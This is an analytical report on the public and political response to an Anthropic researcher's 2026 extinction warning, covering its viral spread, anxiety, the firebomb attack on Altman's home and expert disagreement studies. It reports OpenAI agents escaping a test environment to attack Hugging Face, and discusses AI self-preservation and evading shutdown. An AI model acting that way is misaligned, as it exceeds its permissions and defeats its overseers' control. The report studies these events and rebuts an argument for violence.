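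Marcus thinks that working at a lab gives people no special knowledge of how wars are fought or how societies survive. He says he has never seen anyone who fears extinction explain with any sophistication how a machine would kill everyone. He also says their warnings have made the labs richer, because investors "toss in billions more" each time. He offers no figures for this claim, and it faces the same difficulty as the wider charge that the warnings are marketing. But he usefully separates what Coxon saw from what Coxon predicts, which most of the coverage did not do.

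Coxon's friendlier critics wanted evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon named no dangerous project, published no documents and proposed no law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower" because he was only repeating in public what researchers discuss in private. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he thinks the race itself is irresponsible, as he seems to.

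Forlini also complained that Coxon left the public with nothing to do. A friend who covers arts and culture had asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and she found no answer in the thread, in which he appealed mainly to other AI researchers. In interviews, Coxon did suggest a temporary ban on making models more capable.

### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's resignation with earlier warnings from inside the industry.

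| Warning | Main message | Views on X | After the Hugging Face attack? | After most Americans had turned against data centres? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety has lost out to products | 6.1 million | No | No |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | The world is in peril | About 1 million | No | Opinion was turning |
| Letter from lab employees, July 2026 | Government should support tools for pacing AI | No comparable count | Yes | Yes |
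| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | AI could kill everyone within years | Over 170 million | Yes | Yes |

The speakers' position inside the industry can't fully explain the public alarm, because Leike and Sharma were insiders too. Leike's post did not say that anyone would die, though Lichtenberg calls it "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Coxon's warning was also unusual because senior people who had not resigned agreed with it in public the same night. Someone who leaves a company may have a grudge against it, but that is harder to suspect of an employee who praises the company's efforts and still gives these odds.

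Hinton and Amodei had already given figures similar to or higher than Hubinger's. Hubinger gave his after Coxon had posted, so it can't have started the spread, though it may have sped it up. Hourly view counts for the two posts would help show whether it did.

The timing gives more support to the idea that the Hugging Face attack played a role. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to LBC's *They're gambling with our lives*, Reuters reported on the weekend before Coxon resigned that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a community-edited German website earlier in the year. Unlike readers of Leike's post in 2024, people who read Coxon's thread that week could connect it to something AI had already done.

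Anger about data centres fits the dates equally well. Opposition became the majority view in the United States in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of Americans thought that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both moved to pause or restrict construction. Many people were therefore ready to think badly of AI companies. That doesn't show that they were readier to believe that AI could cause human extinction, and Lichtenberg has no data connecting the two. Worry about jobs had been growing for several years, so its timing explains less.

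The employees' letter is a problem for both explanations. More than 1,300 people had signed it, according to Fortune (2026). It came after the attack and after opinion had turned against data centres, yet it caused nothing like the September alarm. The attack and the backlash were therefore not enough to cause such alarm, though they may have been necessary. Perhaps the letter had less effect because it lacked a single person whom television could interview, or because its request for tools to pace AI was too dull. Coxon's resignation differed from the letter in so many ways that researchers can't tell from one success which difference mattered. They could learn more by comparing countries. If the thread spread just as well where nobody was arguing about data centres, anger about them was probably not essential.

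Organisation must have helped the thread spread. Coxon had arranged the newspaper exclusive, friends amplified the thread, and Daniel Kokotajlo's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan came out the same day. But campaigners had organised and paid for publicity before with far less effect, and Interconnects suggests that nobody involved knew how far this thread would go. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that a response like this "is not the sort of thing anyone can manufacture".

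Luck may explain a lot of it. Lichtenberg cites the idea of an availability cascade, from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it, and so more people repeat it. A cascade can carry a true claim as easily as a false one. Simple arithmetic shows how sensitive such a process is. If every view of a post leads through reposting to r further views on average, with r below 1, and the post starts with V₀ views, then

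total views = V₀ / (1 − r).

With 100,000 initial views and r = 0.9, the total is 1 million, about as many as Sharma had. With r = 0.9994, it is about 167 million. An audience only 11% more inclined to pass the post on thus produces 167 times as many views. Real posts don't spread so neatly, but a slightly more worried public, a few famous reposters or a quirk of X's algorithm could each have made an enormous difference, so the view count is a very poor measure of how much public opinion had changed.

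### Amodei's essay and the political response

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

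The essay proposed specific measures, which were part of what Forlini had found missing from Coxon's thread. All of them were for companies and governments, so an ordinary reader could do little except support them. Amodei also asked to pace AI development, not to end it, so the essay only partly answers Newport's objection that people were giving these odds and carrying on. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Amodei agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed with him. His support made it hard to treat Coxon as a lone eccentric. It also suited those who believed that the resignation was part of a plan to win regulations favourable to the largest companies.

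The first step soon raised the question of who would do the evaluating. More than 100 people who work in AI signed a letter asking for evaluators who are meaningfully independent of the labs. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave the BBC a start date for the work.

In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, cited Coxon in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". President Trump, by contrast, said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed, and that "whoever wins AI wins". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia also argued against a broad slowdown. Huang said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. China dismissed the American executives' concerns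 as "fearmongering", which was discouraging for anyone hoping the two countries would coordinate the pace of AI.

In *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, the blogger Ann Althouse (2026) was dismayed to see the subject dividing left from right, which reminded her of climate change. But in the same post she searched Coxon's denial for loopholes and wondered whether he had worked with Sanders, which shows how easily the subject becomes partisan. Critch and Krueger had worried about the same kind of politicisation in 2020.

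Nearly nine-tenths of the thread's views came in the first two days. It had over 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September and more than 170 million two weeks later. The argument lasted longer, with Pirate Wires still investigating Coxon in late September. In October, Ball published his essay in Prospect, and Pinker and Alexander exchanged open letters. By then people were arguing much less about Coxon than about whether to believe such warnings.

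### How calm the discussion was

Several people at the labs said what they believed, and Hubinger was unusually precise. He named the outcome, the time span and a minimum probability, but did not state his assumption about whether anyone would build superintelligence. If Coxon is right that executives soften their language for the press, this openness was an improvement. It may not last, given how angrily some people responded to Hubinger. Forlini hoped that Coxon's lack of detail would at least make it easier for others to speak, since they would not feel they had to prove their case first.

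Many listeners heard the claim without taking in much of the argument. Patrece Lucas, a mental health counsellor in Detroit, sent Coxon's CNN interview to her group chats. A few friends agreed with her, and others, she said, "think I'm the weird friend". Byrnes's chief executives at least based their doubts on the mistakes they see AI make every day. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* noted that left-leaning critics of AI were rejecting the warning by reflex as more industry nonsense. It said the probabilities sounded like a late-night dormitory conversation, but urged readers not to dismiss the underlying report that AI agents often do things their makers did not intend.

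Opponents did worst at finding out where they disagreed. Pinker's letter argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, and that any intelligent system can know only what it learns by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still and at some point surpass people. They exchanged real arguments, but Alexander also wrote that he would enjoy watching Pinker squirm on a stage, which gave Pinker little reason to concede anything.

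A reader responded much better in a comment under the Interconnects essay. The reader asked the writer to treat the objections as "sincere inquiry" and went through his claims one at a time, pointing out, for example, that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were never supposed to coordinate with each other. The reader guessed that their underlying disagreement was about whether AI progress would soon slow, since a slowdown would make all the other dangers easier to manage.

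## Anxiety and violence attributed to extinction warnings

People who object to the effects of extinction warnings usually worry that the warnings may leave some listeners too anxious to live normally and may push a few towards violence. Most of the evidence for either harm comes from individual cases, which can show that the harm is possible but not how common it is. To measure that, researchers must also count the people who heard a warning and were fine.

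### What therapists told reporters

None of the experiments on extinction messages measured distress, so the best-known accounts come from therapists. Jenny and Justin Matthews, a married couple who both treat anxiety, had more clients worried about AI in the month Coxon resigned, according to CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026). Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told the New York Times that she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. She also said that even clients outside the technology industry were affected, according to The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*. The therapist Rachel Wood asked psychologists at a workshop in Oregon whether their clients raised existential worries about AI, and about half said yes, according to her account in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

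Therapists can use "existential" to describe many kinds of distress. The psychiatrist Tracy Foose described her reaction to AI as a kind of existential terror, but she was afraid that someone could copy her face and voice well enough to fool even her. The psychologist Yuxin Sun traces clients' existential dread to a loss of control and meaning. Wood's own clients often grieve over how fast and irreversibly the world is changing, and many people wonder what they still have to offer as AI takes over human tasks. Someone can have all these worries without expecting anyone to die, so the Oregon therapists may have heard much less about extinction than their answers suggest.

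Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford University's AI Index, thinks most distress over AI is about more immediate problems. Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026) names job loss as the most widespread of these fears. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association says in the article that people who lose their work can lose their sense of purpose along with their income.

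The clearest account of distress after a warning comes from a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire, who thought about AI almost constantly for several days after reading the latest predictions of doom. But she had also just learned that people use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, and she has obsessive-compulsive disorder, which draws her into spirals of worry. Her case suggests that extinction warnings can contribute to serious distress in a vulnerable person, but it doesn't establish how much they contributed or how many other people react the same way.

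### Why these accounts don't give a rate

Half of the therapists at a workshop hearing about a worry is very different from half of their clients having it. If each therapist has n clients, and each client independently has a probability p of raising the subject, then the share of therapists who hear about it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each therapist had 30 clients, half of the therapists would hear about it even if only 2.3% of clients raised it. The therapists would give the same answers if 50% of clients raised it and all of those clients saw the same half of the therapists.

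Therapists' clients are also unrepresentative of the public, since they have sought help and can usually pay for it. Thompson's clients are mostly high-achieving technology workers. Reporters tend to interview therapists who have noticed a trend, and a therapist who has just read about AI anxiety may be quicker to notice or ask about it. These biases probably make the problem look more common than it is, although therapists also miss distressed people who never seek treatment.

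Surveys avoid some of these problems, but most of the available figures don't measure anxiety about extinction specifically. The therapy company Thriveworks found that about one in four Americans named AI as a source of anxiety, according to Boston 25 News' *Survey*. That figure combines people who fear extinction with those worried about their jobs or privacy. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey of more than 3,400 American adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026. These are large increases, but a person can be more concerned than excited about AI without suffering from anxiety.

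A study of more than 20,000 American adults in JAMA Network Open, a medical journal, found that people who used AI more had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and irritability. Fear of extinction is unlikely to explain this pattern, because the study concerned people's use of AI, and frequent users tend to worry less about AI than other people do. Depressed people may turn to chatbots more often.

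The ABC poll separated extinction from job losses, but it measured how high people thought each risk was, not whether thinking about it kept them awake. To estimate the distress each fear causes, researchers would need to ask a representative sample about each fear separately and give the same people a standard anxiety questionnaire. They would also need to account for people who were already anxious, because they may worry about everything.

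### Advice for people who are distressed

Jenny and Justin Matthews advise people to limit how much they read about AI and to focus on what they can control. Justin also recommends researching AI out of interest rather than fear. For physical symptoms such as chest tightness, Jenny suggests that people name five things they can see, four they can feel, three they can hear, two they can smell and one they can taste. The New Hampshire woman's therapist reminded her that some things are outside her control.

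This is sensible advice for coping day to day, and a client can stop checking the news at midnight without concluding that the danger is unreal. Some of it would be poor policy for a society, though. Jenny Matthews suggests investing energy elsewhere until there is "more concrete, undeniable information", but people who warn about superintelligence think such information may come too late.

Experts who spoke to the New York Times also suggested doing something useful in one's own life or in public life. The sociologist Sherry Turkle compares distress about AI with depression over climate change, in which people feel that something is deeply wrong but that acting is futile. A small public action might help with that feeling even if it barely changes the risk. This fits research on fear appeals, which emphasizes efficacy, although a sense of having helped can fade quickly if nothing changes.

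People who work on AI risk have a harder time following the usual advice. They can't read much less about the danger, because reading about it is part of their job, and they have some control over the danger itself. Coxon and Marks described how worried staff at Anthropic were, but not how they were coping. The accounts from Thompson's clients come closer to describing how people cope, but most technology workers do not work on AI risk.

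The Week repeats a suggestion from Psychology Today to distinguish goals from values, which could help such workers. A safety researcher whose goal is to prevent extinction could do excellent work and still fail because of another company's decisions. If she values doing honest and useful work, she has something she can achieve day to day.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an exterior gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt in either incident. According to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), authorities allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old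 from Texas, carried out both attacks and had travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman.

California prosecutors filed eight charges, including the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California also charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, according to its press release *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*.

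The evidence of motive comes mainly from a document that police say he was carrying. According to the federal complaint, it discussed "our impending extinction" and called for the killing of AI executives and investors. He allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to commit crimes, he had to lead by example to show he was sincere. The document ended with a letter telling Altman that surviving would be a sign from the divine that he should redeem himself.

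Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, attributes his actions to acute psychosis. She told the court that he had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* reports that she mentioned a history of autism and accused prosecutors of inflating "a vandalism case" to win a billionaire's support. The prosecutor Heather Trevisan replied that he had planned for weeks, and complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. The judge accepted that he might be seriously ill but kept him in jail to protect the public.

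Police also searched for a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. In July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could make him eligible for mental health diversion, which offers treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. The defence was not seeking diversion at that point, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

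A person can be psychotic and still plan for weeks. If the allegations are true, fear of extinction may have determined whom he attacked, even if illness explains why he attacked anyone. Neither illness nor fear of extinction is a complete explanation on its own, because very few people with either do anything like this.

*Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026) reports that gunfire also struck Altman's home within days. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says police arrested two people, who reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, and released them pending investigation. Without a known motive, we can't infer anything from the shooting about the effect of extinction warnings.

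### How people responded

AI safety groups condemned the firebombing. Anthony Aguirre, who heads FLI, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, said it condemned all violence and that the suspect had no role in the group. He had joined its public forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. According to PauseAI, none explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

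Altman published a photo of his husband and their toddler, hoping it would deter the next attacker. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He also says he empathises with anti-technology sentiments but expects technological progress to make the future "unbelievably good", according to GG2's *Texas man faces federal charges over alleged Molotov attack*.

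Some people outside the field celebrated the attack, and Transformer quotes social media users who joked about it or asked where they could contribute to bail. The technology journalist Brian Merchant saw the hostility as part of a story broader than AI safety, about billionaire executives who are barely accountable to anyone. Transformer draws a comparison with the 2024 killing of a health insurance executive, whose alleged killer also attracted fans, although that case involved no warnings of human extinction. A few comments can't establish what the public thought, but they suggest that people can approve of violence against executives without fearing human extinction.

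Fortune (2026) called the suspect an "AI doomer", a label that opponents also give to researchers who had just condemned the attack. A reader who knew the label only from that article could easily assume that the researchers were dangerous too.

### Whether believing the warnings justifies violence

Transformer describes how a radicalised young man might reason that attacking an AI company was the lesser of two evils. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

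1. If companies continue building superintelligence, everyone will probably die.
2. It is permissible to harm a few people to save a great many.
3. Attacking the people who build AI would prevent superintelligence.
4. Therefore, someone who believes the warnings should attack them.

People can use this argument to draw opposite conclusions about those who give the warnings. If the argument is valid, the warnings look like incitement, or the people giving them may not really believe what they say, since nearly all of them are peaceful.

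Both conclusions fail if attacks would not stop development. Several companies in more than one country are building advanced AI, and thousands of people know how to build it. A company can replace a chief executive, and its competitors would carry on in the meantime. Someone can therefore be certain of the first step and still reject the third.

Violence would also make the danger harder to reduce. MIRI and others want an international agreement, which would need the support of governments, voters and many people inside the labs. Attacks would give officials a reason to treat campaigners as a security threat, and would give researchers a reason to keep their fears private. Craig Missakian, the US attorney in the case, has already said he will treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows it was meant to change public policy.

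This objection is stronger for people who take extinction more seriously, because they have more reason to avoid damaging efforts to prevent it. An attack that made an agreement slightly less likely, and so raised the risk of extinction by only 0.01 percentage points, would cause 830,000 deaths in expectation.

Altman endorsed pacing AI development five months after the attack, so one attack did not make cooperation impossible. But the main campaign groups had condemned the attack immediately. Executives would have much less reason to trust campaigners who excused an attack or carried out more.

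Someone in a mental health crisis may persuade himself that his plan is the exception to these practical objections, but violence of this kind is also wrong in itself. Executives and the guards outside their homes have a right not to be killed, and the usual justification for using violence to defend others requires an immediate attack that nobody can stop in another way. Superintelligence is an uncertain future danger to which thousands of people contribute, and those who fear it can still vote, campaign, publish and refuse to work on it. Even a strict utilitarian who thinks no right could outweigh billions of lives should want people to follow a firm rule against political killing, because people who think they must kill to save the world are usually wrong about what the killing will achieve.

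Yudkowsky's Time article endorsed airstrikes on rogue data centres. The proposal is alarming, and critics have good reason to object to it, but it describes governments enforcing an agreement and gives individuals no authority to use violence.

How committed believers behave is better evidence than the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares, who have warned of extinction for years, write books and meet politicians, including Senator Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026. Polls could identify many more believers, but many people who tell a pollster that extinction is likely have probably not thought about it enough for their behaviour to be useful evidence.

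### Whether speakers are responsible

The best case for holding speakers responsible is that they can predict that somebody will react badly, even if they can't predict who. If a warning reaches 100 million people and each has a one in 50 million chance of becoming violent because of it, the expected number of attackers is two. No survey or experiment of ordinary size would detect an effect that rare, so the lack of a measured increase in violence does not show that a warning is harmless. A speaker who tells a huge audience that a few named people are about to kill everyone, and that ordinary politics has failed, is risking those people's lives.

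Some speakers have gone well beyond describing the danger. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a campaigner, to lead its public engagement, but parted ways with him little more than two weeks later, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to "burn them down", meaning the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. Most listeners presumably understood that, but a speaker with a large audience has to consider the few who might not.

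The best argument on the other side starts from the possibility that the warning is true. If researchers kept quiet about every danger that might provoke someone unstable, the least stable listeners would determine what everyone else could know, and the public would lose the chance to reduce the danger peacefully. The attacker also makes his own choice. If he is too ill to make one, a different frightening idea might have had the same effect.

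Transformer adds that decades of warnings about climate change have not produced the violence against oil executives that one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. The comparison is useful, but Transformer gives no count of attacks, and some AI warnings give humanity only a few years, which can make elections and treaties seem too slow. Transformer also suggests that political organising gives angry people a better outlet. This may help most people without stopping everyone. The suspect in this case had spent about two years on the forum of a peaceful campaign, and Newsday quotes his lawyer as saying that he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures".

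People who warn about extinction from AI are responsible for how they warn, but not for every act by someone who heard them. They can give their honest probability, say how uncertain it is, suggest something lawful to do, and explain why violence would be wrong even if they are right about AI. Nobody has measured whether these habits prevent attacks, but they take little effort and don't require understating the risk. The same applies to the people who run AI labs, some of whom have given such warnings.

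## Why experts disagree: surveys and structured debates

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Field notes that Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun puts it below 1%. Both have spent their careers in computer science, so ignorance of computers can't explain the difference. Researchers have looked for explanations by surveying experts, examining their arguments premise by premise, and paying people who disagree to debate each other for weeks.

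### Whether fear of extinction is a fringe view

Many experts take the danger of human extinction from AI seriously, so critics who call this fear a fringe view among experts are wrong if they mean that few do. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 38% of the researchers who replied gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In Field's smaller survey of 111 experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

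The critics have a better case if they mean that few experts expect extinction. The median answers in the AI Impacts survey were 5% or 10%, and those figures included outcomes that people survive. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated", and 42% thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was too far away to be worth worrying about. He defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. His results date from 2025 at the latest, and some of the 42% may have changed their minds since.

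The 77% and the 43% add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that people overstate the risks. Someone who puts the risk at 2% but keeps hearing others put it at 20% could easily hold both views.

### Tools, agents and unfamiliar terms

About two-thirds of Field's respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Their answers formed two clusters. People who agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that the risks are overstated. People in the other cluster expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. The first group generally wanted AGI sooner than the second.

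The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
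| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The average answers of safety researchers and academics differ by about a third of a point on whether dangerous drives will emerge, but by more than a point and a half on whether people can always turn the system off. If that pattern is real, the two groups disagree much more about control than about AI systems' drives. But the safety researchers' averages are based on about ten people at most, so a few unusual respondents could have produced the pattern.

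Many respondents knew little about AI safety research. Instrumental convergence, which is central to the extinction argument, is the idea that gathering resources and avoiding shutdown would help with almost any goal. Of all the experts, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and 33% for the alignment problem itself. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

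He suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing this research. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that belief. Concern may also lead to familiarity, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. And someone can know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, but only 37% knew even a little about the term "instrumental convergence", the theory behind that prediction.

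### Where the arguments part

*Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, is a study of people who know the subject well enough to discuss it at length. The researchers used language models to extract arguments about AI from the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast, which ran from 2018 to March 2026. They sorted the premises into causal claims, forecasts, claims about present facts, value judgements and definitions. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

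Guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The models compared each optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, for a total of 9,182 pairs, and found that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. They then looked for the root disagreements in each pair, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

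| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Speakers talked about present facts more than anything else but disagreed about them much less than one would expect. Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about what AI will do or about cause and effect.

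LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree about what AI can do now, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and spread quickly through the industry. If someone uses an AI to manipulate people, he says, those people's own AI assistants will block it, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more while rewriting itself, with no second chance. The two disagree about whether progress will be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a disaster, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a failure that nobody survives.

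Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the study may have missed some moral disagreement, although it used models to try to fill in missing premises. It also compared optimists with pessimists about existential risk, which is a different dispute from the one between alignment researchers and present-harm critics. Bristow and colleagues trace part of that second dispute to values. Two people can agree, for example, that the risk is 2% and still disagree about whether reducing it deserves more money than fighting discrimination. Bristow and colleagues add that the two communities have in many cases hardly interacted, so they may not be addressing each other's arguments.

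### The 2022 persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together people who disagreed in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants included experts on AI and other dangers, and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting events over the next year or two). They worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments.

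*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two groups ended far apart. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For any catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the difference was much larger for AI.

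Experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, for instance, and superforecasters in 2035. Both groups expected such advances much too late. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* mentions a September 2025 follow-up that found superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI systems went on to achieve. This is a reason to trust their forecasts about AI less, but it doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction, because someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

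Readers of the results wondered whether the participants had engaged with each other. Scott Alexander suspected that many had never encountered the arguments that AI could cause extinction before, and that they could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant, by contrast, admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent advances were hype. He said he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed.

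### Eight weeks of argument

FRI tested these suspicions in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. It recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. The "concerned" group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI. Many were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project.

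Participants argued on a private forum and were paid by the hour. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group. Both had to summarise the other's views and then look for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls and stepped in a few times when forum discussions became combative. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

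The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the economy below $1 trillion a year. The table gives the median answers.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
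| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five points, but little of that change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of the six mentioned learning how often other species died out after humans arrived, the only reason that sounds like it came from an argument.

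Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either. At the end of the study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of its opponents' arguments closely matched what the opponents themselves wrote. One sceptic wrote in the voice of the concerned group, complaining of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". Unfamiliarity with the case for extinction risk may explain some of the scepticism in Field's survey, but it can't explain the views of these 11 sceptics, who could repeat that case themselves.

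In the summaries, sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, while concerned participants argued that survival would require many things to go right. Either side can make the outcome it doubts look improbable by breaking it into enough steps. For example, five independent steps that each have a 50% chance will all happen only about 3% of the time. This calculation depends on accurate probabilities for each step, and it fails if the steps aren't independent.

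### What would change their minds

Participants and staff thought of about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which time would settle by 2030. They turned 33 of them into questions for quick ten-minute forecasts and studied four in more depth. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely a catastrophe would be after it. The estimate after a "no" follows from

P(D) = P(C) × P(D | C) + [1 − P(C)] × P(D | not C),

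where D is an existential catastrophe and C is a "yes" to the crux.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
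| The median superforecaster gives at least 5% to extinction from AI | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row don't necessarily fit the formula.)

Each group would be most swayed by a change of mind among people it already trusts. If leading alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. This may be conformity, but it is also reasonable to think that people whose judgement you respect have probably learned something important if they change their minds.

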